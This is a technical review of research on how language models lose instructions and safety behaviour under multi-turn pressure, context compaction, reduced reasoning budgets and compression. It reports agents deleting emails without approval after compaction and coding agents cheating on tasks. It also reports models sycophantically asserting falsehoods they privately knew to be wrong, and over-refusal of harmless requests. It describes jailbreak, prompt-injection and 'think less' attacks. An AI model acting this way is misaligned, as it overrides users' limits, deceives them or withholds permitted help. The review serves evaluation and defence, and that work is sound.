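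Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies act as precedents. They edited the conversation history, replacing those replies with either a neutral sentence offering help or clean replies that another model had written without seeing the conflicting instruction. Both replacements improved compliance, and the clean replies improved it more. A model that has broken a formatting rule is therefore more likely to break it again, partly because its own reply serves as an example.

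The researchers also estimated how much influence each role had on the start of the next reply:

I(R) = JSD(P with the whole prompt, P without role R)

P is the set of probabilities for the next token, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different two of these sets are. The system prompt's influence is zero if deleting it doesn't change the probabilities. In single-turn tests of the ISE model, the system prompt generally had more influence than the user when the model passed. In multi-turn tests, the system prompt no longer had more influence, even when the model passed. Liu and colleagues treat this as an association, since deleting text also changes the prompt's length and the position of everything after it.

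Their fix, IHDec, calculates these influences as the model writes and shifts the token probabilities when a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher one. It raised ordinary Llama's multi-turn score from 31.2% to 50.7% but roughly doubled the response time. It also requires access to those probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

Models also lose track of instructions that nobody has contradicted. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on a single user instruction fell by more than 11% as the conversation grew, and by more than 40% when models had to follow several instructions at once. This fits the earlier finding that unrelated exchanges alone could make Gemma-4-31B stop obeying a language rule.

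### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents usually get their standing rules from a file they read at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a rule works better in a short file or near the top, as developers often assume, in 1,650 sessions with Claude models. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, which the agent never added without the instruction.

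McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance ranged from 60.0% to 67.7% across the file lengths and was 64% both with and without the contradiction. The evidence that length and contradiction don't matter is fairly strong. The study could have missed effects smaller than about 6 points for position and the number of files.

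These results may not conflict with the multi-turn hierarchy tests, because the contradictions were of different kinds. McMillan's was a static line in another file. In the hierarchy tests, a user contradicted the rule directly, and the model's own violation then stayed in the conversation history. McMillan's rule was also trivial and unrelated to safety. The study is good evidence against putting much effort into rearranging a short instruction file, but it doesn't show that agents keep following a safety rule while a user argues against it.

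The study did find a decline within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance. If compliance starts at 70%, the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. After ten more functions, the odds fall to 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ = 1.31, a compliance rate of about 57%.

McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied by task. Compliance did not decline steadily when the agent added a login system, but on a dashboard task each additional function was associated with 17% lower odds of compliance. Compliance sometimes seemed to recover late in a session because the agent had moved on to types of files where it nearly always complied. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the 16th to 23rd. Testers should therefore compare the same kind of output early and late in a run.

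### Twenty-five turns of persuasion

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how long models hold a correct position against a persistent user. Another model played the user, reading each reply and choosing from 24 ways to push back. The test used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A conversation ended in collapse when the model asserted the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each point:

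| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In all four models, factual accuracy failed before resistance to stereotypes did. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes models for endorsing stereotypes but doesn't teach them to defend a fact against someone who keeps disagreeing. The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never stated the correct answer. The stereotype figures leave out some harmful replies. For example, one model told a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a threat, but this did not count as collapse because the model never stated the stereotype as true.

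These totals can't fall, because a conversation that has collapsed stays in the count. The collapse rate among the remaining conversations better shows whether a model weakens. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on false facts in 42% of conversations in the first five turns. It collapsed in 34% of the remaining conversations over the next five turns, then 21%, 7% and 7% in later five-turn blocks. The rate fell probably because the conversations most likely to collapse had already done so. Gemini's rate rose from 51% in the first five turns to 86% in turns 6 to 10, so a five-turn test would have missed its worst stretch.

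By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed on 50% of the false facts when the simulated user adapted its pushback to the model's replies, but on only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Tang and colleagues did not run 25 turns of neutral conversation, so their results can't isolate the effect of conversation length.

Many of the collapses were failures of honesty rather than knowledge. When a model collapsed on a false fact and its reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct position 83% of the time for DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. Another limitation is that Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, including its own, although a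 human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

Multi-turn pressure can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the dataset. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that read images, found that it made sycophantic reasoning more common on PathVQA and less common on the other datasets.

Sycophancy results also depend on how sycophancy is measured. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a five-turn test that records when a model first changes its position and how often it does so. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes this approach because the user never offers a good reason to change, so a model that ignored all evidence would score perfectly. A sycophancy test should therefore include some users who are right. Judging one reply at a time can also miss a model that gives way gradually without switching sides.

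### Drift away from the assistant's usual character

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can drift into another character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, averaged its activations across them, and subtracted the result from the average for its normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close a reply is to the model's usual character.

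Simulated users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Turn count alone can't explain the difference, since all four areas had the same limit.

The latest user message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis quite well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information, and how-to questions brought it back toward its usual character.

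Drift makes harmful replies more likely but does not guarantee them. When the researchers had Qwen play different characters and asked it harmful questions, distance from its usual character correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the usual one, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted from its usual character and later encouraged suicidal thoughts, much like the failure OpenAI described.

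The researchers also tested a repair called activation capping, which keeps the model from moving too far along the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a position of 3 up to 5 and leaves a position of 6 unchanged. Capping activations at several layers reduced harmful replies to character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. Only someone who can change a model's activations can use this method.

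Drift may also level off. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when an older Llama model talked to itself. In *Drift No More?* (2025), the user asked for small departures from the original instructions at every turn, and *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes the resulting drift as stable rather than a runaway decline. The 2026 paper's own tests found that compliance under pressure leveled off after the second turn. A steep drop over the first few turns is therefore a poor basis for predicting compliance at the 50th.

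### Standing instructions that compaction drops

Compaction can remove a rule without any pressure from the user. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test modeled on reports that an agent had deleted someone's emails. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

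The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterward in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. It may not have helped more because a summary could also describe the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five follow-up messages, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent tests would.

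Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the effect of compaction from that of context length. Seven models received a rule, worked through other tasks, and then got a request that would break the rule. None broke it while the rule was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen deleted the rule from a summary, and never when Chen restored it. Because 5,900 tokens is a short context, the experiment doesn't rule out a length effect in much longer ones.

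The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Shorter summaries were also riskier. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still included the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Company-specific rules failed first. Compaction increased violations of these rules, such as a ban on outside email, by 50 points on average, but it increased violations of general safety norms, such as protecting private data, by only 6. As with cache eviction, what the models had learned in training survived better than rules stated only in the conversation.

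An operator who watches only task performance may not notice when compaction drops an agent's rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested coding agents on long tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary was missing 0.92 rules on average and the tenth was missing 1.93, because each summary built on the last. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Yet compacting earlier, and therefore more often, hardly changed the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their own files to continue the work, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

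The agents started cheating before the first compaction, so these lost rules do not explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the lost rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has less reason to repeat it in a summary.

Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long transcripts and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the instructions in 44 real coding sessions. Many of these real instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller models, and many of their transcripts joined unrelated conversations, which probably made the inserted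 instructions easier to overlook.

Storing the rules separately and adding them back after every compaction is more reliable than asking for a better summary. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used already told the model to keep constraints, and that wasn't enough. When Chen added the rules back word for word, violations from ordinary compaction fell to zero in all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, and in a further test the agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues used a model to find the instructions automatically and kept more than 90% of them. Putting a rule in the system prompt also works if the software doesn't compact that prompt.

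### How to separate length from persuasion

A tester can put the same final request at the end of several different histories. These invented figures show how often a model gives the right response:

| What comes before the final request | Right response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| One long neutral document | 92% |
| A neutral conversation of the same length | 88% |
| A conversation of the same length with a persistent user | 60% |
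| The same persistent user, with neutral text in place of the model's earlier replies | 75% |

In this example, length accounts for 3 points of the drop, dividing the text into turns for 4 more, and persuasion for another 28. Replacing the model's earlier replies recovers 15 of those 28 points, so more than half of the effect of persuasion depends on the precedent those replies set. The neutral conversation should stay on the same topic as the persuasive one, because Lu and colleagues found that topic alone can cause drift.

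The tester also needs fixed transcripts to compare an original model with a stressed copy, because an adaptive simulated user will say different things to each model, so the two will no longer face the same test. Fixed transcripts solve this but apply less pressure, as the DeepSeek results show. It makes sense to use fixed transcripts to measure the shift and adaptive users to look for failures that the transcripts miss. When calculating uncertainty, the tester counts each conversation as one unit, however many replies it contains.

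To test compaction, the tester runs the same requests before the first compaction and after the first, third and tenth. Each rule needs one request that it forbids and a similar one that it allows. The tester should also save every summary and check which rules it contains. If the agent breaks a rule that is still in the summary, storing the rules separately won't fix the problem.

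## Testing cuts to reasoning and output budgets

Reasoning costs money, so operators have a reason to limit it. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.18 per test task at low effort and $0.95 at maximum, while its score on a general ability index rises only from 51 to 61. The comparison doesn't show whether the model also refuses less or guesses more at low effort.

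### Four ways to spend less

Each way of cutting the cost removes something different:

- Lower effort shortens the thinking, by an amount that the operator usually can't set exactly.
- Switching thinking off removes it completely, so the model has to begin its answer right after reading the request.
- A hard token cap removes whatever comes last, which may be the end of the thinking, the end of the answer or the whole answer.
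- Routing to a smaller model replaces the weights, so safety results for the larger model no longer apply.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort settings often raised overall success but lost some tasks that lower effort had solved. Providers sell effort as a named level rather than a number of tokens, so users can't tell from the setting how much reasoning they receive. A tester should therefore record the number of thinking tokens for every reply if the service reports it.

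The same work found that models can't yet choose the right effort level from a description of the task. An operator can instead start at low effort and retry at higher effort after a failure, but this needs an outside signal, such as a failed software test. A harmful answer usually produces no such signal.

### The case that reasoning protects safety

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI began with a reasoning model that had no safety training. It put the relevant rules in the system prompt, had the model reason and answer, and used a second model to filter the results. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the examples that passed the filter, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied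 with the rules.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why this might make safety depend on thinking. A user wrote a request in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher. o1 decoded it while thinking, recognized that the user wanted to hide a payment from the police, and refused. Without thinking, it would have had to start answering before decoding the request.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But those models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what o1 loses when it thinks less. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the amount of reasoning within o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried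 each successful prompt at the other levels:

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Cutting reasoning from level 5 to level 3 made almost no difference to how often the borrowed prompts succeeded, but cutting it to level 1 nearly doubled their success rate. Each percentage comes from 80 prompts, so the small differences mean little.

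More reasoning did not always help the models resist attacks. In a set of math tests, the researchers told the models to ignore a marked passage, then filled it with examples of wrong answers for the models to imitate. With enough reasoning, the attack almost never worked. But when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, adding reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to do the multiplication.

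Extra reasoning also gave little protection when an attacking model could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful intent, so some of the answers may not have broken any rule. Zaremba and colleagues argue that a model is safe only if it can distinguish instructions from data, has clear safety rules, has learned them, and applies them to the case at hand. They say extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

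Users can also prompt a model to reason only briefly, which makes it easier to mislead. The researchers call this a "think less" attack. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators can watch for it by flagging unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that extra reasoning can also protect open models such as Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of thought has more places for harmful details to appear, so an operator who shows it to users has to score it as part of the reply.

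*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improved robustness most in models that were already robust, and proposes that it helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. If so, cutting reasoning could reduce a well-trained model's protection more than a poorly trained one's, because the poorly trained model had less to lose.

### More safety reasoning in successful refusals

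The amount of thinking may matter less than what it is about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, went through Qwen3-1.7B's thinking sentence by sentence and measured the share of tokens that concerned safety. They used two sets of harmful prompts, one with and without attacks and the other at three levels of complexity:

| Prompts | Thinking tokens | Safety share when it refused | Safety share when the attack worked | Attack success |
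|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SorryBench, attacks | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model thought longest about the most complex prompts, yet those attacks succeeded most often. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety reasoning has to grow with the complexity of the prompt. They also prove this in a simplified mathematical setting, where a prompt mixes one harmful concept with *k* harmless ones. To refuse such a prompt, the model needs a number of safety steps at least proportional to *k*.

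The measurements are only correlational. A model that was already going to refuse doesn't need to plan the harmful answer, so safety would take up a larger share of its reasoning even if that reasoning had no effect on the refusal.

Wei and colleagues also trained models to match their safety reasoning to the risk of the prompt. On WildJailbreak, this training cut the attack success rate against a DeepSeek-distilled model from 68.7% to 5.6%. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the training changed the model's weights as well as its reasoning.

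### The case that the decision comes early

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether thinking changes a model's decision to refuse. The study ran four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals.

The researchers trained a simple probe to predict each model's final decision from its activations at the first thinking token. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliance equal weight, was 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, meaning that when one reply refused and another complied, the probe scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time. The first token's text predicted the decision far less well, so the information was in the activations.

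Early prediction doesn't prove that thinking is useless, because the activations already reflect the whole prompt, and some prompts are so plainly harmful that a model would refuse them with or without thinking. Ri and colleagues therefore also intervened on the thinking.

They cut each chain of thought short at several points and generated eight answers from each. If a share *q* of those answers are refusals, the measure of disagreement is

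4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2, about the score for a 95-to-5 split, and the remaining 80% rarely changed the decision. This suggests that a moderate cut may do little harm on prompts like these, but it doesn't show that a model can do without the first 20%.

Next they compared the majority decision over 32 answers with and without thinking. It stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Thinking tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Thinking did not make any model both refuse more harmful requests and comply with more harmless ones. It therefore seems to have moved the refusal threshold more than it helped the models tell harmful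 requests from harmless ones. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

The reasoning text could also mislead readers, because a model that appears to be weighing a request may already have settled on its response. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer.

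Ri and colleagues then tried nine published defenses on each of the four models. Three add safety reminders or checks during thinking, and six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. After RAPO training, Qwen3-8B complied with 34.7% of the harmful prompts, down from 86.9%, but refused 35.0% of the harmless ones, up from 6.0%. GPT-OSS-20B got worse on both measures after RAPO training, but the researchers had to adapt RAPO to that model's format, which may have made the training less effective.

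### Whether the two sides can be reconciled

Prompt difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues, who scattered fragments of harmful requests through long texts, also varied GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort. These are the percentages of responses that did not fulfill the harmful request:

| Effort | Fragments alone | Fragments in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 | 12 |
| Medium | 91 | 40 |
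| High | 92 | 63 |

Cutting effort from high to medium lowered the score by 1 point when the model saw only the fragments and by 23 points when it had to find them in a long text. Extra effort also helped most when the fragments were hardest to combine. In Ri and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the model usually saw the whole request from the start, so it had less to uncover by reasoning.

Some of the gain at higher effort may still come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. In Ri and colleagues' tests, thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues did not report whether higher effort made GPT-OSS-120B refuse harmless objectives built from fragments, so a tester should include such objectives at every effort level.

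The evidence that training matters is more mixed. Of the models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse when thinking. It was also the only OpenAI model, which fits the idea that training determines how a model uses its reasoning, but a single model is weak evidence. Fu and colleagues found that a safety training method called SafePATH raised a small DeepSeek-distilled model's safe responses to fragmented requests from 34% to 82%. It also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 41.2%, so much of the improvement may have come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

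Difficulty is the better-supported explanation because it held within one model, where the weights and training were the same. A low effort setting can therefore pass an operator's test of plain harmful requests and still fail on harder ones.

### Hallucination and effort

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks models 6,000 factual questions and lists many of them at more than one setting. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct:

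wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The "wrong" column below gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. All figures are percentages:

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28 | 62 | 86 |
| GPT-5, low | 37 | 47 | 76 |
| GPT-5, medium | 39 | 49 | 80 |
| GPT-5, high | 41 | 49 | 82 |
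| GPT-5.1, none | 29 | 64 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 38 | 32 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 29 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38 | 38 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 44 | 45 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 41 | 45 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 46 | 32 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47 | 45 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 56 | 40 | 91 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 16 | 66 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 22 | 72 | 91 |

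More effort raised accuracy in every model here, but it had no consistent effect on whether a model admitted ignorance. Switching thinking off doubled GPT-5.1's wrong answers. GPT-5.2 had the same hallucination rate with thinking off as at medium effort, and a much higher rate at extra high effort. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave more right answers at high effort, but also more wrong ones. With 6,000 questions, chance could explain a difference of only a percentage point or two.

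Gemini 3 Pro's results show why a tester needs both the hallucination rate and the total number of wrong answers. At high effort, the model gave fewer wrong answers overall because it answered more questions correctly. But its hallucination rate rose from 85% to 91% because it declined less often on the questions it didn't get right. An operator who looked only at the hallucination rate might choose the lower effort setting, which gives users more false answers.

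Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses the same definition but drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Argon has its lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at high effort, so an operator who runs it at a lower setting can't assume the same rate.

### Refusal, instruction hierarchy and physical safety

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, could provide the same comparison for refusal, but they often cover only one setting. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in ChatGPT, because most usage is at that level, and its capability tests at the highest. This is sensible if only one setting is practical, and it avoids overstating the model's safety at low effort. But paying users can raise GPT-5.6 Sol's effort with a slider, and Ri and colleagues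 found that more thinking can make a model comply more. Safety scores at one setting can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would comply more or less at higher effort.

A model's name may not identify which version OpenAI tested. The versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that it released for ChatGPT in August 2026 differ from the July versions still running in its coding tool, Codex. A tester therefore needs to know the release date as well as the effort level.

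Evidence on the instruction hierarchy comes mainly from Zaremba and colleagues' tests of the older o1 models. They gave the models a question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead. As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. More reasoning may not improve compliance with every rule. Kariyappa and Suh found that models broke formatting rules because their reasoning left out the system instruction, and longer reasoning helps only if it includes that instruction.

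Newer tests may be too easy to reveal an effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of resistance to instructions hidden in connected services, even at its lowest setting, so that test can't show whether more thinking would help.

When a model acts in real time, longer reasoning also delays its actions. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical environment. OpenAI's Sol had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher level. The count may have risen after medium because a slower response leaves less time to avoid an obstacle. But the study ran 36 episodes per model at each setting, or 288 across all eight models, so the difference between Sol's medium and higher settings may be noise. Testers should keep the environment moving while the model thinks, because pausing it would hide the effect of the delay.

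None of these studies measured sycophancy in the same model at different effort levels, so a tester has to do that from scratch.

### Unfinished answers are not refusals

A token cap can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on how the tester counts replies that never finish. These invented figures are for 100 harmful requests:

| Outcome | Full budget | Capped | Capped, then made to answer |
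|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 60 | 82 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Empty or unfinished, nothing harmful | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The cap raises the safety rate from 90% to 92% if every reply that isn't harmful counts as safe, but lowers it to 60% if only refusals count. Leaving out the unfinished replies gives 60 out of 68, or 88%, but this is also biased, because the prompts that need the most thinking are the most likely to run out of tokens.

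The last column shows what the model would have decided. Ri and colleagues used this method when a chain of thought reached their limit of 16,384 tokens. They inserted the marker that ends the thinking and gave the model up to 1,024 more tokens to answer. At most 0.88% of the original models' replies needed this, so it hardly affected their results. With a cap of a few hundred tokens, it could affect most replies.

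Forcing the model to answer measures its judgment on a short budget, while the raw replies show what users receive. A tester should report both. A user who gets an empty reply may retry with a higher limit, and an operator who gets complaints about empty replies may turn thinking off.

Evaluators also need to read partial replies, because a set of harmful instructions is still harmful if the cap cuts it off after the useful part. An agent can cause damage by stopping halfway through a harmless task, for example after deleting an old file but before saving its replacement. A safety monitor that reasons before it gives a verdict can run out of tokens before reaching one.

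### How to test each cut

A tester should change one limit at a time. When comparing levels of reasoning effort, the tester should set the token cap high enough that truncation doesn't affect the comparison. When testing the cap, the tester should keep effort fixed, lower the cap in steps, and record how many replies finish at each step.

The null comparison is a second run at the original reasoning effort. It needs several replies per prompt because reasoning models usually run with some randomness (Ri and colleagues used the recommended temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0).

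Some prompts should be hard to judge without reasoning, such as encoded requests and harmful objectives split into fragments, and each should have a harmless version. Some factual questions should be ones the model is unlikely to answer correctly.

A tester checks a router by sending every prompt through the live service and recording which model answered. The tester then runs the same prompts on each model directly to help locate the fault. If the small model fails on a request that the large one refuses, the operator can change the routing rule, but this won't help if both models fail.

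## Predicting which behavior fails first

The leading theory is that stress reverses close decisions. A small disturbance can change the outcome when a model is only slightly more likely to refuse a request than to fulfill it, but not when it is much more likely to refuse. If this is right, a tester could measure how close a model's decisions are before compressing it, and expect the behavior with the most close decisions to fail first.

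### Margins and noise

Suppose a model scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. The decision margin, m, is the chosen option's score minus its nearest rival's. Stress changes both scores slightly, so the margin becomes m + ε. The theory assumes that the change ε follows a normal curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The decision flips when ε is negative and larger in size than m, which has the probability

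P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The table gives the chance of a flip for a wide and a narrow margin:

| Margin | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 45.0% |

The behavior with the narrow margin fails first. But when σ doubles from 1 to 2, flips rise by 13.6 points for the wide margin and only 9.3 for the narrow one. A behavior that looks reliable at one value of σ can therefore deteriorate quickly as σ increases.

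A high success rate doesn't guarantee wide margins. Two models may both refuse 95% of harmful requests, one by a margin of 2 and the other by 0.5, and comparing their refusal rates before compression would not distinguish them.

Under the formula, noise can also flip at most half of a model's decisions, because with only two possible outcomes, even unlimited noise just turns each decision into a coin toss. Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache. Xu and colleagues attribute such sudden collapses to narrow refusal margins, but narrow margins alone would explain a loss of only about 50%. Something else must have pushed the model toward compliance, or damaged its replies so badly that they no longer reflected a choice between refusing and complying.

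### Why equal instability can produce unequal losses

Suppose that every decision has a margin of exactly 1σ, so that 15.9% of them flip in either direction. The effect on the overall rate depends on where it started:

| Original rate | Lost (points) | Gained (points) | New rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.1 | 0.8 | 80.7% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 14.3 | 22.7% | 15.9% |

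If a share f of decisions flips, a rate r becomes r + f(1 − 2r). When f is about 15%, a 95% refusal rate falls by about 14 points while a 50% rate stays the same, even though both behaviors are equally unstable. Refusal may therefore appear to fail first only because its rate usually starts high.

Undirected noise should make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model starts by refusing 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, for example, the noise lowers its separation (d′) from 2.93 to 1.62. DeepSeek-7B with a 3-bit cache roughly fits this prediction, since it refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B does not, because its refusal threshold moved while its separation stayed the same.

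It helps to measure lost refusals as a share of the original refusals, and new refusals as a share of the requests originally fulfilled. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals, but it refused about 23% of the requests it had originally fulfilled (44 of 192). Its refusals were somewhat more stable than its compliance, although they looked fragile when judged only by the share lost.

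### Tests on reward models

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on eight reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chat model or choose the best of several answers. Reward models suit the theory well because each decision compares two scores. The researchers ran the models at 16 and 4 bits on 2,985 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark, and calculated σ from how much the gap between the two scores changed.

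Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of the flips were in decisions whose original margin was less than 2σ. In the Qwen3 models under the NF4 format, 24.9% of all decisions were in this range at 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0% at 8 billion. The share of RewardBench decisions that flipped also fell with size, from 6.8% to 1.2%, because the larger models' margins were wider relative to the noise.

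The same data show how the starting rate distorts a comparison. Simple 4-bit rounding of the smallest Qwen3 model flipped 258 right decisions and 110 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 5 points. Before rounding, the model had made about 2,613 right decisions and 372 wrong ones, which means that 10% of the right decisions flipped, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. The wrong decisions were less stable, and accuracy fell only because there were far fewer of them.

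The formula was better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to flip than at predicting how many would flip. It overestimated the total in all 30 settings, usually by 20% to 45%. In tests on fresh data, every predictor based on the margin ranked the flips equally well (AUROC of 0.927), so the normal curve added nothing to the ranking. Measuring churn directly gave a better estimate of the total on similar data.

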